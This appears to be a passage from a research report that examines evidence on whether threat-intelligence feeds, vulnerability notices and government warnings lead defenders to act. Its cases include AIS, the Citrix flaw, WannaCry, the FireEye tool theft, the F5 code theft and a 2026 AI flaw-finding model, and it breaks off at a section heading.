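Jin and colleagues studied indicators outside AIS that anyone can obtain for free. They identified 84 services connected with STIX and found ten that published data openly. From these they collected 10.4 million records dated between October 2014 and April 2023, which left about 6.4 million after they removed duplicates. They then compared the records with results from services that scan suspicious files and addresses, such as VirusTotal.

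The ten sources together published an average of 2,063 new records a day, while AV-TEST, a testing institute, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. This comparison understates coverage, because many of those programs are slight variants of one another and blocking a single server can stop thousands of them. Still, a subscriber to all ten sources would have had specific information on only a small part of the threats in circulation.

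Whether the information came in time depended on its type. The feeds listed 72% of web addresses on or before the day they first appeared on VirusTotal, but they listed file fingerprints much later. For WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, only two feeds listed the earliest known sample, 96 and 109 days after its first detection. For Mirai, malware that takes over household devices such as cameras, the delays were 55 and 43 days. The feeds listed later variants faster, after 10 to 50 days on average, but that is still too slow for malware that is active for a day.

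More than 90% of the records were simple indicators, such as file fingerprints and web addresses, which gave defenders something to block but little else. In the older version of the format, only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that a security system could use to detect the attack. Of the records meant to name an attacker, 19% wrongly named a piece of malware or a technique instead.

To check accuracy, Jin and colleagues looked up about 673,000 indicators on VirusTotal, which checks each one with many detection engines. At least one engine recognised 97% of the web addresses, 78% of the files, 51% of the internet addresses and 40% of the domain names. An unrecognised indicator may be a mistake, a threat that has passed, or a real threat that the engines missed. The high figure for web addresses depends heavily on PhishTank, which collects reports of fake login pages. It supplied about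 87% of the web addresses, and the engines recognised nearly all of these. They recognised 78% of the web addresses with no named contributor.

### Overlap between feeds

Only 4.1% of the records in one service also appeared in another. If the services were all drawing at random from the same set of threats, such a small overlap would mean that each covered very little of the set. For example, if two feeds each list 10,000 malicious addresses and have 400 in common, the second lists 4% of the first feed's addresses, and so probably about 4% of all malicious addresses. The total would then be about 250,000, most of which neither feed lists.

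This estimate fails if feeds specialise. A feed that tracks fake login pages will hardly overlap with one that tracks infected cameras, even if each covers its own field well. Whether or not feeds specialise, a defender who wants broad protection needs several, and each adds records to sort through. Jin and colleagues say earlier studies also found most data to be unique to one feed, but elsewhere they describe one of those studies as finding significant overlap.

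The 4.1% figure covers only free services, because the study left out commercial feeds. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much a free list adds to what the security industry already knows. It followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose more than 4,000 volunteers collected malicious domains during the pandemic and published a free blocklist. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them. A large overlap was to be expected, because the coalition mostly gathered material from existing industry sources.

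The coalition also checked submissions automatically against VirusTotal, using a high threshold that kept false alarms low but often excluded domains its own members had found. Many defenders already block the domains that many detection engines recognise, so the check tended to remove the volunteers' most original contributions.

The list did better on COVID-19, its original subject, where existing systems covered only 25.1% of the domains. But these domains made up just 1.4% to 3.6% of the list, so about 10 to 27 of every 1,000 listed domains were both related to COVID-19 and new to those systems.

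Bouwman and colleagues asked whether making threat data free helps defenders act, and they call the COVID-19 result promising. Defenders must know about a domain before they can block it, but the 25.1% figure measures existing systems' coverage, not what the list's users blocked. Jin and colleagues go further when they summarise the study, and say that public blocklists were more successful than existing defences at stopping COVID-19 phishing. Supporting that claim would require data on who loaded the list and which attacks it stopped.

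### Whether defenders use what they receive

Jin and colleagues say they did not track whether companies adopted the data. The audits of AIS contain some evidence on use, but from very few participants. For the 2022 audit, the inspector general interviewed three federal agencies and five other participants. They generally said the information was not consistently useful, and that most indicators had too little context for them to decide what to do. Some indicators were false alarms, including addresses that participants later found were harmless.

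On a large service, even a low error rate can lead subscribers to block many harmless addresses or files. The public collection received about five million indicators in 2024. If one in a thousand was harmless, a subscriber that blocked them all would have made about 5,000 such mistakes. CISA has since improved its list of known harmless items to filter out and added a score showing whether other sources support an indicator.

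For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all of them private organisations, and those interviewed said they found AIS useful. Participants who value a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so these responses don't show that opinion has improved since 2022.

CISA officials described several obstacles to using shared threat data. Participants had less trouble with the volume of data than with picking out what mattered to their industry. Some devices can't store every indicator, so their owners have to choose which to keep, and some owners avoid unsorted data altogether. Many commercial security products don't fully support the latest version of the data format. Smaller organisations often lack the staff to send indicators automatically, although they can email a description of an attack.

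CISA made one judgement about value, and it was unfavourable. Alongside AIS, it had shared secret indicators with a few companies that run critical infrastructure, including 2,315 indicators in 2023. It stopped because it found this sharing "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted".

Some agencies use shared indicators. The Treasury's security centre logs those it receives and scans the department's network for matches, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). To judge the scans' value, one would need to know how many found an intruder that no other tool had detected.

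The joint report concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies used the information appropriately. But the Act mainly requires inspectors to assess policies, secrecy markings, privacy and barriers to sharing. They must also report what actions agencies took, but not how many attacks those actions stopped. GAO, Congress's audit office, likewise reported in 2023 that all seven agencies had developed the required policies, though an agency could meet all these requirements without blocking an attack.

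### Looking for prevented attacks

Supporters of the Act say sharing prevents harm. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry group for the security of industrial equipment, says it lets CISA and the FBI warn other potential victims before attackers reach them. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone and internet companies. The firm says cooperation between companies and the FBI led to the containment of the intruders in the United States and to warnings for 80 other countries.

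Sharing may well have helped in that case. But the threat was serious enough to give the companies and the FBI strong reasons to cooperate even without the Act, and investigators worked together as well as sharing lists of indicators. The case doesn't show how much of the containment depended on the law or the indicators.

The lack of documented successes is weak evidence that sharing threat intelligence fails, because prevented attacks leave little trace. When a firewall blocks a connection, the only record may be a line in a log, and nobody learns whether the connection would have led to a break-in.

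Comparing break-ins at companies that use AIS with break-ins elsewhere would not show whether sharing reduces them. If 2% of companies suffer a serious break-in each year and sharing cuts this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 11,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIS had 105 direct participants in 2024, and they probably differ from other companies in how well they protect themselves.

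Blocked connections are far more common than break-ins, so they would make a better measure. A participant could record when each shared indicator arrived, when it first matched a connection, and whether another defence would have blocked that connection. The indicator's added effect on blocking is the number of connections that no other defence would have blocked. Analysts could then examine a sample of those connections to estimate how many were real attacks.

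Researchers could also test Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) using old logs, without withholding indicators from anyone. Many companies that don't use AIS keep months of network records, which researchers could search for connections to addresses that AIS had already published at the time. If a break-in followed such a connection, a subscription might have prevented it. Matches with harmless traffic would show how many false alarms AIS would have caused.

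Sudden changes in the supply of indicators could also help show whether they prevent attacks. The federal agency withdrew its nine million indicators because of concerns about its own data, not because the danger to participants had changed. If those indicators had been stopping attacks, intrusions should have risen afterwards at participants that relied on AIS alone, compared with those that also paid for commercial feeds. The arrival of the new platform in 2024 should have had the opposite effect. Researchers would need participants' records from before and after each change. CISA would probably have to make supplying them a condition of membership, since only ten of 135 participants answered the inspector general's questions.

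## What recipients say in surveys, interviews and inquiries

Scans and server logs can show that an owner ignored a warning but not why, so researchers have to ask. The people who answer are mostly those who noticed the warning. Surveys and interviews are therefore useful for finding reasons for inaction, but they give a poor estimate of how common it is.

### Who answers

One German trial has both scans and a questionnaire for the same website owners, which gives an idea of how large this bias can be. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) describes the data-protection trial, in which owners had to correct a setting in Google Analytics. Two months after the first notices, the researchers told everyone they had contacted that it had been a study and invited them to answer a questionnaire. They had sent about 4,000 notices and got 477 usable replies,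 about 12%.

Of those who replied, 362 answered a question about how they had fixed the setting and 54 answered one about why they had not, so about 87% of this group had fixed it. Scans showed that 56.6% of all the notified sites had done so. The 87% is rough because owners could skip questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. False claims don't explain it either, since the researchers tailored the questions to each site's final status. Owners who had acted on the notice seem to have been far more likely to reply.

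Owners also preferred the less effective of the two contact methods. When asked how they wanted to hear about such problems in future, 85% chose email and 28% chose letters (they could pick both). But 60% of those who got a letter had fixed the setting by the end of the trial, compared with 49% of those who got an email.

Trust didn't predict action well either. Owners rated a private citizen the least trustworthy of the three senders, but they fixed 56% of sites after hearing from the citizen and 54% after hearing from university computer scientists, a difference that could be due to chance. Maass and colleagues suggest that some owners feared the citizen was preparing legal action. Of the owners who rated an online tool for checking their sites, 87% found it helpful, but a similar tool had made no significant difference in the nameserver trial.

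### Official guidance in Britain

A random sample avoids part of this bias, because it includes organisations that never noticed a warning. For DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), researchers questioned 2,112 British businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. (DSIT is the government department for science and technology.)

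Answers depend heavily on how the interviewer asks the question. When businesses had to say in their own words where they had looked for security advice, 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's expert body. When interviewers read out the names of government schemes and guides, 58% recognised at least one. The first question probably understates awareness because people forget where advice came from, while the second may overstate it because some people say yes to any plausible name. A few months after the government launched a code of practice for software suppliers in May 2025, 22% of businesses said they had heard of it, compared with 17% who recognised Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the survey has tracked for about ten years.

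The 58% was up from 38% a year earlier, but the newer list included two extra schemes. Recognition of the three main older schemes also rose, so the longer list probably explains only part of the increase.

| Employees | Looked for outside advice in the past year | Recognised Cyber Aware, a public campaign | Recognised Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 41% | 29% | 14% |
| 10–49 | 58% | 30% | 25% |
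| 50–249 | 71% | 44% | 56% |
| 250 or more | 61% | 60% | 64% |

The figures for the largest companies come from fewer than 80 interviews per question and could be about 11 percentage points too high or too low.

Among businesses that recognised any of the guidance, 38% said they had changed something because of it and 46% said they had done nothing. About 22% of all businesses reported a change. Nobody verified these reports, and companies might have made some of the changes, such as buying new antivirus software, without the guidance. The share of businesses that changed something because of the guidance is therefore probably well below 22%. Businesses with 50 to 249 employees were more likely to report a change than those with fewer than ten (49% compared with 36%).

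Many smaller businesses leave security decisions to someone else. Across all businesses, 27% named an outside consultant or IT supplier as a source of advice, and only 4% named any public body. The head of one small company told interviewers that the IT supplier had the final say. Warning that supplier might achieve more than warning the company, since one supplier can act for many customers.

### News and fatigue

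The British researchers also held 44 longer interviews, which give some idea of how organisations react to general warnings. People from organisations of every size brought up recent news of large cyberattacks without being asked, and several said their directors had started to take more interest. Some doubted that this interest led to any changes.

In the survey, the share of businesses that trained their staff stayed at 19%, and the share that carried out a risk assessment hardly changed. But the share with a board member responsible for security rose from 27% to 31%. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share that required two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43%. The survey doesn't establish whether the news caused either increase.

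Some interviewees worried that too much government advice would make people stop paying attention, particularly if they doubted that a message really came from the government. Something similar happened in the German trial after only three messages. The third message invited owners to complete the questionnaire, but some who had already fixed the setting recognised the sender, didn't read the message properly and asked why the researchers were contacting them again.

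Hennig and colleagues interviewed 42 owners of hacked websites, many of whom had overlooked the notice or taken it for spam. Their fatigue came mainly from the other messages in their mailboxes, so a sender could not relieve it by issuing fewer warnings. Security teams in large companies receive many more genuine alerts, along with false alarms from their own tools, so the website owners' experience is weak evidence about how those teams cope.

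### The Dutch inquiry into the Citrix flaw

*Kwetsbaar door software* (2021), a report by the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), follows one warning from the sender to the people who had to act on it. The board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters, examined a flaw in software made by the American company Citrix. Many employees use the software to log in to work from home, and about 80% of Dutch central government bodies used it.

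Citrix announced the flaw on 17 December 2019, before it had a patch, and told customers how to block attacks by changing the server's settings. The instructions also showed attackers where to look. Large-scale attacks began around 10 January 2020, and Citrix released the patches between 19 and 24 January.

Citrix had contact details for only about 10% of the organisations that used its software, because it sold most of it through partners. The contact was often a receptionist or someone in the purchasing department. Some partners did not want Citrix to approach their customers. Some customers also did not want to hear from Citrix, partly because a company that ignores a warning may be liable for what follows. Citrix sent more than 124,000 emails to about 36,000 organisations, but it did not start until 17 January, a month after the announcement.

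The Dutch government's cyber security centre published its first advice on 18 December. By 9 January it had outside researchers' lists of more than 700 Dutch servers that were still vulnerable. It warned the owners it was responsible for, which were central government bodies and providers of vital services. It believed the law did not let it pass identifying details to most other organisations, although the Safety Board says another reading was possible. After 10 January the centre's director allowed it, on public interest grounds, to share the details with response teams for sectors such as health care and local government. The centre also decided not to scan for vulnerable servers itself, partly because lawyers feared testing a server might count as breaking into it.

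On 11 January, volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure began emailing owners at guessed addresses, such as info@ and security@. They later phoned owners who had still not acted, but receptionists who had never heard of the institute did not always put the calls through.

Scans by security researchers found 3,700 vulnerable Dutch servers on 23 December and about 700 by 8 January. Owners had therefore dealt with roughly four in five before the volunteers wrote to anyone. The institute's count then fell from 546 on 13 January to 112 on 17 January, and to five by early March. The drop of nearly 80% in the first four days was much faster than any response in the controlled trials, but the volunteers' emails were only one possible cause. In the same week, news outlets reported attacks through the flaw, and several large organisations switched their servers off.

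### An urgent warning with a secret reason

On 16 January the centre advised organisations to consider switching off their Citrix servers. Citrix had just announced that its temporary fix did not work for one version of the software. Citrix withdrew the statement the next day, but the Safety Board concluded that the centre had missed the correction. On 17 January the intelligence services reported an acute threat from foreign states to a central government body. Ministers then had the centre issue stronger advice, which told government bodies and vital services to switch off their servers or explain why they had not. The centre published this advice widely, but the intelligence behind it was a state secret.

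Most recipients complied. Of the 56 central government bodies that used Citrix, 42 switched their servers off, as did about 80% of the municipalities and all nine of the provinces that used it. Some probably didn't need to. Several organisations told the inquiry they believed they had already applied the temporary fix correctly, but switched off anyway because they felt pressure from above and did not know the reason for the advice. They had wanted to know whether someone was threatening a particular organisation or the advice was a general precaution. The intelligence service declassified its report on 20 January, but the centre still did not share it with them.

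After the shutdowns, some municipalities could no longer pay certain benefits, and hospital patients lost access to their electronic records. One government body had identified only 60% to 70% of the tasks that depended on Citrix, and found after the shutdown that none of its digital processes worked. The Ministry of Economic Affairs left its servers on because it believed it had taken sufficient measures in time, and because switching them off would have stopped food inspections and, as a result, much of the meat trade. These organizations could hardly apply the cost-loss rule, because they had little information about the chance of an attack, and at least one of them badly misjudged how much a shutdown would disrupt.

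Some owners installed patches and were still not safe. In July 2020 the security company Fox-IT reported that intruders still had access to 25 Dutch Citrix servers whose owners had installed the patch only after the break-in. In another Citrix case, in July 2025, the Dutch prosecution service had to take systems offline even though it had applied the recommended patches. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the patches had not fully removed the flaw.

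### Reasons for doing nothing

The reasons recipients gave fall at different steps between sending a warning and acting on it. The table combines the Dutch inquiry with the two German trials. The counts out of 54 come from the owners who told Maass and colleagues why they had not corrected the Google Analytics setting. Each owner could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Evidence | Could a better warning help? |
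|---|---|---|
| Not received | 22 of 54 did not know about the problem; Citrix lacked contact details for most users | Only with better addresses, or the legal power to share them |
| Not trusted | 6 of 54 thought the notice did not look serious; owners of hacked sites took theirs for spam | Partly |
| Not relevant | 12 of 54 gave it no priority; Dutch organisations could not tell whether the urgent advice applied to them | Yes, if it says who is at risk and why |
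| No staff or skill | 20 of 54 did not know how to fix it and 10 had no time; Dutch security companies were too busy to help everyone | Instructions can replace some skill but not time |
| No safe moment | The Dutch ministry could not stop food inspections | Rarely |

Mistrust is hard to overcome because the same feature can reassure one reader and worry another. In the questionnaire, 49 of 377 owners said the logo or letterhead made them trust the notice, while 46 of 252 said its layout made them suspicious. Some found a paper letter convincing, but another wondered why anyone would bother to send one.

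The 54 owners gave 70 reasons between them. Better delivery, a more credible appearance and clearer instructions might have dealt with 48 of these, or about two-thirds. That share is probably too high for most warnings. It excludes owners who ignored both the notice and the questionnaire, and Maass and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that was easy to fix and that owners had no good reason to leave alone. Owners only had to change a setting in Google Analytics, which is far less disruptive than shutting down a hospital's records.

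For harder repairs, knowing about a flaw is often not enough to get it fixed. Maass and colleagues report that in the 2016 trial by Li and colleagues, 46% of the recipients surveyed had already known about their flaw, but only 16% had tried to fix it. They also cite research on system administrators by Dietrich and colleagues, which traced insecure settings largely to social and institutional causes. Warning an administrator cannot do much if a manager refuses to allow downtime.

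A warning can tell an administrator whether a temporary fix is good enough to avoid downtime. Dutch organisations needed that information in January 2020 but got conflicting advice. Fox-IT said publicly that it had no reason to doubt Citrix's temporary fix, while the government told organisations to switch off their servers.

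## Cases where defenders were told that attack tools or software secrets had been stolen

In three other cases, the warnings followed a theft rather than the discovery of a flaw in one product, as with Citrix. Attackers stole hacking tools from an American intelligence agency, testing tools from a security company, and source code from a maker of network equipment. These cases are the closest precedents for a notice that a model has been stolen, because the senders knew that an attacker had gained something useful but did not know whom the attacker would use it against.

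### EternalBlue and WannaCry

For more than five years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Windows computers with EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw the agency had not reported to Microsoft. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and officials decided to alert the companies whose software was at risk. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post article, republished by the Daily Herald, that relies heavily on former officials.

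On 14 March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, about a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Fortune (2017) noted that Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw but had credited no one for this one, and concluded that the government must have tipped the company off. Customers received the patch without being told that a tool for exploiting the flaw had been stolen.

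Hospitals in England got a clearer warning, which was specific, came from a known sender and had a fix ready to install. NHS Digital, which supported computer security in the National Health Service, asked them on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the health service's chief information officer, gives the dates as 16 March and 25 April, and says the second alert followed a tip from the telecommunications company BT about a specific threat.

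On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

Before the attack, national health bodies had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed the alerts. Afterwards, HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, asked trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, whether they had applied the patch. At least 59 of England's 236 trusts had not fully applied it, and 110 did not reply or would not say. Between 25% and 72% of trusts were therefore not fully patched eight weeks after the first alert.

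Many of these trusts had responded to some extent. Several told HSJ that they had started to install the patch but missed some computers, or had held back because they feared crashing old clinical systems. Others may never have started. NHS Digital's review found that organisations with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones took no action to improve. Trusts also had other alerts to deal with besides those about this flaw, as NHS Digital issued 39 in total between March and May 2017, or about three a week.

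WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England, which ran the emergency response, estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, although no organisation reported harm to a patient.

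The list of infected trusts does not reliably show which trusts had patched. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions. NHS England believes WannaCry reached those regions early, before a security researcher found a way to stop it that evening. Barts Health, which reported the most cancellations to HSJ, said it had fully applied the patch and blamed machines running Windows XP, an old system for which Microsoft released no patch until after the attack. The auditors say that every infected organisation had some machines that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Smart cites them for the broader claim that none of the 80 disrupted trusts had applied the patch.

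Most of the infected machines worldwide could have had the patch. Bitsight examined 160,000 infected computers and found that 67% ran Windows 7 without the latest updates, according to The Washington Times (2017). Microsoft still supported Windows 7, and its patch had been available for 59 days.

In late June NotPetya, another piece of malware, used the same exploit. It could also spread without the flaw, so an unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a press report that North Korean and Russian attacks with the NSA's stolen tools cost more than $10 billion. Better patching would have prevented only part of that loss.

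### What the private warning to Microsoft was worth

In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier (2017) argues that the NSA's warning to Microsoft prevented "a true disaster". We can't know what would have happened without the warning, but a rough calculation shows how much a head start can matter.

If owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 36 days, the pace that Tenable reports for Windows flaws, about 32% of machines would still have been vulnerable when WannaCry struck, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Suppose instead that Microsoft had learned of the flaw only when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in mid-April, and had needed two weeks to write a patch. Owners would have had only 14 days to install it, and about 76% of machines would still have been vulnerable. If the patch had taken more than four weeks, no machines would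 have had it in time.

On these assumptions, the warning to Microsoft cut the number of vulnerable machines by more than half. It could have cut infections by an even larger share, because a self-spreading program spreads faster when more machines are vulnerable. But the calculation may overstate the warning's effect. Without the warning, owners would probably have hurried to install a patch for a tool that was already public, and Microsoft might have found the flaw without help. Tenable's figure also describes a different period.

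The NSA could have given Microsoft more time by reporting the flaw years earlier, but it would have lost a tool that one former employee said produced an "unreal" amount of intelligence. It warned Microsoft only after the theft had made staying silent less useful. In this respect, the agency resembled the companies in Gordon and colleagues' model, which share less information than would be best for everyone because most of the benefit goes to others.

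### FireEye's testing tools

FireEye, an American security company, tested its customers' defences with tools that imitated real attackers. On 8 December 2020, it announced that a state-backed attacker had stolen these tools (FireEye, 2020). The tools ranged from simple scripts to complete attack frameworks. Many were already public, and none exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. FireEye did not know whether the attacker planned to use or publish them.

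FireEye told everyone at once that its tools had been stolen, and its notice was unusually practical. It included hundreds of detection rules for widely used security programs, which would help defenders recognise the tools on their networks. It also listed 16 flaws to patch to make the tools less effective. Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, summarised the advice as two tasks, patching those flaws and loading the rules. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) also directed defenders to the rules, and said the agency had received no reports of anyone misusing the tools.

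Some defenders didn't have to load the rules themselves. FireEye had put them into its own products and shared them with partners, including the Department of Homeland Security. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, worked to add the protections to its products and praised FireEye for releasing more than companies in its position had before. Customers of either company could gain some protection without reading the notice.

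The response of system owners is harder to judge. Two weeks after the notice, Qualys counted 7.54 million cases of the listed flaws on 5.29 million of its customers' machines (Revankar, 2020, *Qualys Security Advisory*). Eight flaws in Microsoft software made up 99.84% of the cases. Microsoft had already released patches for all eight, the newest four months earlier and the oldest more than six years earlier.

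The count shows that many cases remained unpatched, but not how much owners had patched since 8 December. If Qualys had found 10 million cases the day before the notice, owners would have fixed a quarter of them in two weeks, but if it had found 7.6 million, they would have fixed less than 1%. A second count some weeks later would have helped, but Qualys's February follow-up, *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach* (Paturi, 2021), repeated the December figure.

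Even a large fall would have been hard to attribute to the notice, because by the time of Qualys's count FireEye had disclosed that its attacker got in through tampered software from SolarWinds, whose products many organisations use to manage their networks. The US government ordered its agencies to deal with the SolarWinds software immediately. That order may have led some security teams to check everything they ran and left others no time to fix old Microsoft flaws.

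The theft also gave owners little new reason to patch. Paturi lists criminal and state-backed groups, including a ransomware gang, that were already exploiting the most common flaws. One more attacker with one more set of tools would barely have raised the probability of attack in the cost-loss rule. An owner who had left a flaw open for years despite those attacks was unlikely to close it because of this news. The detection rules, however, were new to defenders.

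In testimony to Congress early the next year, FireEye said it had produced more than 500 countermeasures and had seen no evidence that any attacker had used the stolen tools. The countermeasures may have made the tools too easy to detect to be worth using. But the thief had broken into a leading security company without the tools and may never have needed them, or someone may have used them without being noticed. The absence of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the notice worked.

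### F5's source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that large organisations use to direct traffic to their websites and applications. In October 2025, F5 disclosed that an intruder had stolen part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 26-01* (2025), on 15 October. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's explanation that the stolen files could give a state-affiliated attacker a technical advantage.

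The NSA and FireEye lost finished tools, whereas F5 lost material that someone could use to develop new ones. F5 could not publish a detection rule for an attack that no one had designed yet, but it could fix the flaws described in the stolen files, and it released patches with the disclosure. According to Daily Security Review's *F5 Releases Urgent BIG-IP Patches After Stolen Vulnerability Breach*, the directive told agencies to patch quickly, list the F5 devices they owned and make them harder to attack. Reducing outsiders' access to the devices was more useful than patching against flaws that an attacker might later find by reading the code, because it doesn't require defenders to know the flaw.

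F5 discovered the breach on 9 August, 67 days before the directive. Such a delay gives a supplier time to prepare patches, but it also gives the thief time to study the files while customers don't know to be more careful. Even without a patch, customers could have restricted access to their devices or watched them more closely in August. Whether the delay was wise depends on how many would have done so and how likely the thief was to attack before the patches were ready.

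The warning spread quickly after F5 and CISA made it public. The directive bound only federal agencies, but on 16 October the defence contractor Lockheed Martin passed it on to its suppliers. Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025) listed the products concerned, including devices that F5 no longer supported. On the same day, WaterISAC, an organisation through which utilities share security information, told water utilities about the directive in *CISA Releases Emergency Directive to Mitigate Vulnerabilities in F5 Devices* (2025). It updated the notice a week later, after F5 had published answers to many customer questions.

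These messages show that the warning reached organisations outside the federal government within a day, from senders they already knew. They don't show how many recipients patched their devices. Lockheed Martin and WaterISAC could have asked each recipient how many F5 devices it had, how many it had patched and when. However, the German trials suggest that recipients that had patched would be the most likely to answer.

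Internet scans can supply part of the answer, but they are easy to misread in this case. A patched BIG-IP device may remain visible from outside, so a steady number of visible devices doesn't mean that owners ignored the warning. If the number falls, some owners may have disconnected their devices and others may have put them behind another layer of protection, perhaps without patching. Researchers need to know which software version each device runs, and they need a count from before 15 October for comparison.

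Tracing harm to the theft is even harder. Investigators could identify EternalBlue inside WannaCry because it was a recognisable piece of software, but an attacker who finds a flaw by reading stolen source code can exploit it in the same way as one who found it independently. A later attack on BIG-IP would therefore not prove that the theft was to blame, nor would a year without attacks prove that the directive had prevented any.

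### Suppliers and users

Each of the three warnings led to something defenders could install or search for. Microsoft and F5 issued patches, and FireEye published detection rules and its list of flaws. Without these, a defender such as a hospital would have learned only that a capable attacker had become more capable, and could have done little with that information.

In each case, a supplier provided the useful part of the response. The NSA warned one company, Microsoft, which responded by patching every supported version of Windows. NHS Digital sent its alerts to a whole health service, and at least 59 trusts were still not fully patched afterward. FireEye's rules reached other companies' customers because a competitor adopted them. F5 was itself the supplier, so it could start work on patches before it told anyone else.

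Warning one supplier probably did more than warning thousands of users, but the two were not really alternatives. The health service alerts relied on a patch that Microsoft had already written, and the patch protected only the machines on which someone installed it. Without the patch, an alert might still have led some trusts to change their firewall settings, which the National Audit Office says would also have guarded them against infection. It is unknown how many more trusts installed the patch because of the alerts, so the difference between the effects of the two warnings can't be calculated from these cases.

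Working through a supplier also leaves some users unprotected. Microsoft's March patch did not cover Windows XP, which still ran on about 5% of the health service's computers and equipment, including some scanners that only the manufacturer could update. F5's patches could not help owners of devices that the company had stopped supporting. These owners needed advice on isolating or replacing their equipment, either of which costs much more than an update.

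A private warning to a supplier may also leave users unaware of how urgent the patch is. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, told the Washington Post that the process of informing Microsoft had worked, but that no senior official then told the public how serious the flaw was. A public statement in March might have persuaded more owners to install the patch, though NHS Digital had told hospitals that it was critical against a specific threat, and many still did not finish installing it. Vivid descriptions of danger also did not help much in the controlled trials. A statement might have had more effect on directors who control budgets and can approve downtime than on technicians who already knew about the patch.

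### How much the attacks themselves changed behaviour

None of the three cases has a comparison group, and in the best documented one, WannaCry, many defenders acted only after the attack. Dark Reading's *Speed of Windows 10 Adoption Not Affected by WannaCry* reports a survey in which 86% of respondents had taken preventive measures after hearing about WannaCry. The patch had been available for two months by then. The survey doesn't show how many of these respondents had already installed the patch and were only taking extra precautions. It was also conducted by 1E, which sells software for managing updates and so has an interest in finding that companies were unprepared.

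The health service's response also sped up once the attack had begun. On Friday 12 May, national bodies asked every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or, if WannaCry had already struck, repaired the damage. By Sunday evening, 3,486 GP practices, or 44%, had the patches they needed. That figure includes any practice that had patched before Friday, so it doesn't show how many patched in response to the attack. Most practices were closed for the weekend, and Smart says many needed a visit from a technician, so the other 56% had not necessarily ignored the warning.

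An attack makes the danger certain and visible to directors, and it often brings extra staff and a demand from above for proof. After WannaCry, the health service tried to keep the demand for proof in place. Its new rules required organisations to confirm within 48 hours of a serious alert that they had plans to act on it. HSJ describes this as a duty to act within 48 hours, but under the rule as Smart describes it, a trust could comply by having a plan, even if it hadn't installed a patch.

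Researchers would need patching records from before 12 May to separate the effect of NHS Digital's alerts from the effects of the patch and the attack. Later records would be of little use because nearly everyone had heard about the attack by then. Researchers could compare English trusts with similar hospitals abroad that received the same Microsoft patch but no alert from their government. If the English trusts had patched faster after 17 March, but had not been faster with earlier updates, the alerts would be a likely cause.

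Comparing the three cases with one another doesn't solve the problem. Huge damage followed the theft of EternalBlue, while FireEye saw no use of its tools, but other differences between the cases could explain this even if nobody had acted on FireEye's quick and detailed disclosure. The Shadow Brokers made a powerful tool available to any criminal, whereas FireEye's thief is not known to have published anything. FireEye's tools also relied on flaws that already had patches, and according to the press report that Schneier quotes, the NSA's purpose-built tools were probably more useful than FireEye's.

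## How defenders responded in 2026 to warnings about AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026, most defenders received a warning without the detection rules or patches that FireEye and F5 had supplied with theirs. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious software flaws and exploit them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Hacker News (2026), these organisations were meant to find flaws in widely used software before attackers did. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

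For everybody else, the announcement was a general warning that attackers might soon have a similar tool. The events of 2026 are therefore the closest thing to a test of how defenders respond to a general warning about AI, but a poor one, because the news left no unwarned group for comparison. Anthropic also used the model to send thousands of specific warnings to the people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The effects of the two kinds of warning are easy to confuse.

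### What financial regulators asked banks to do

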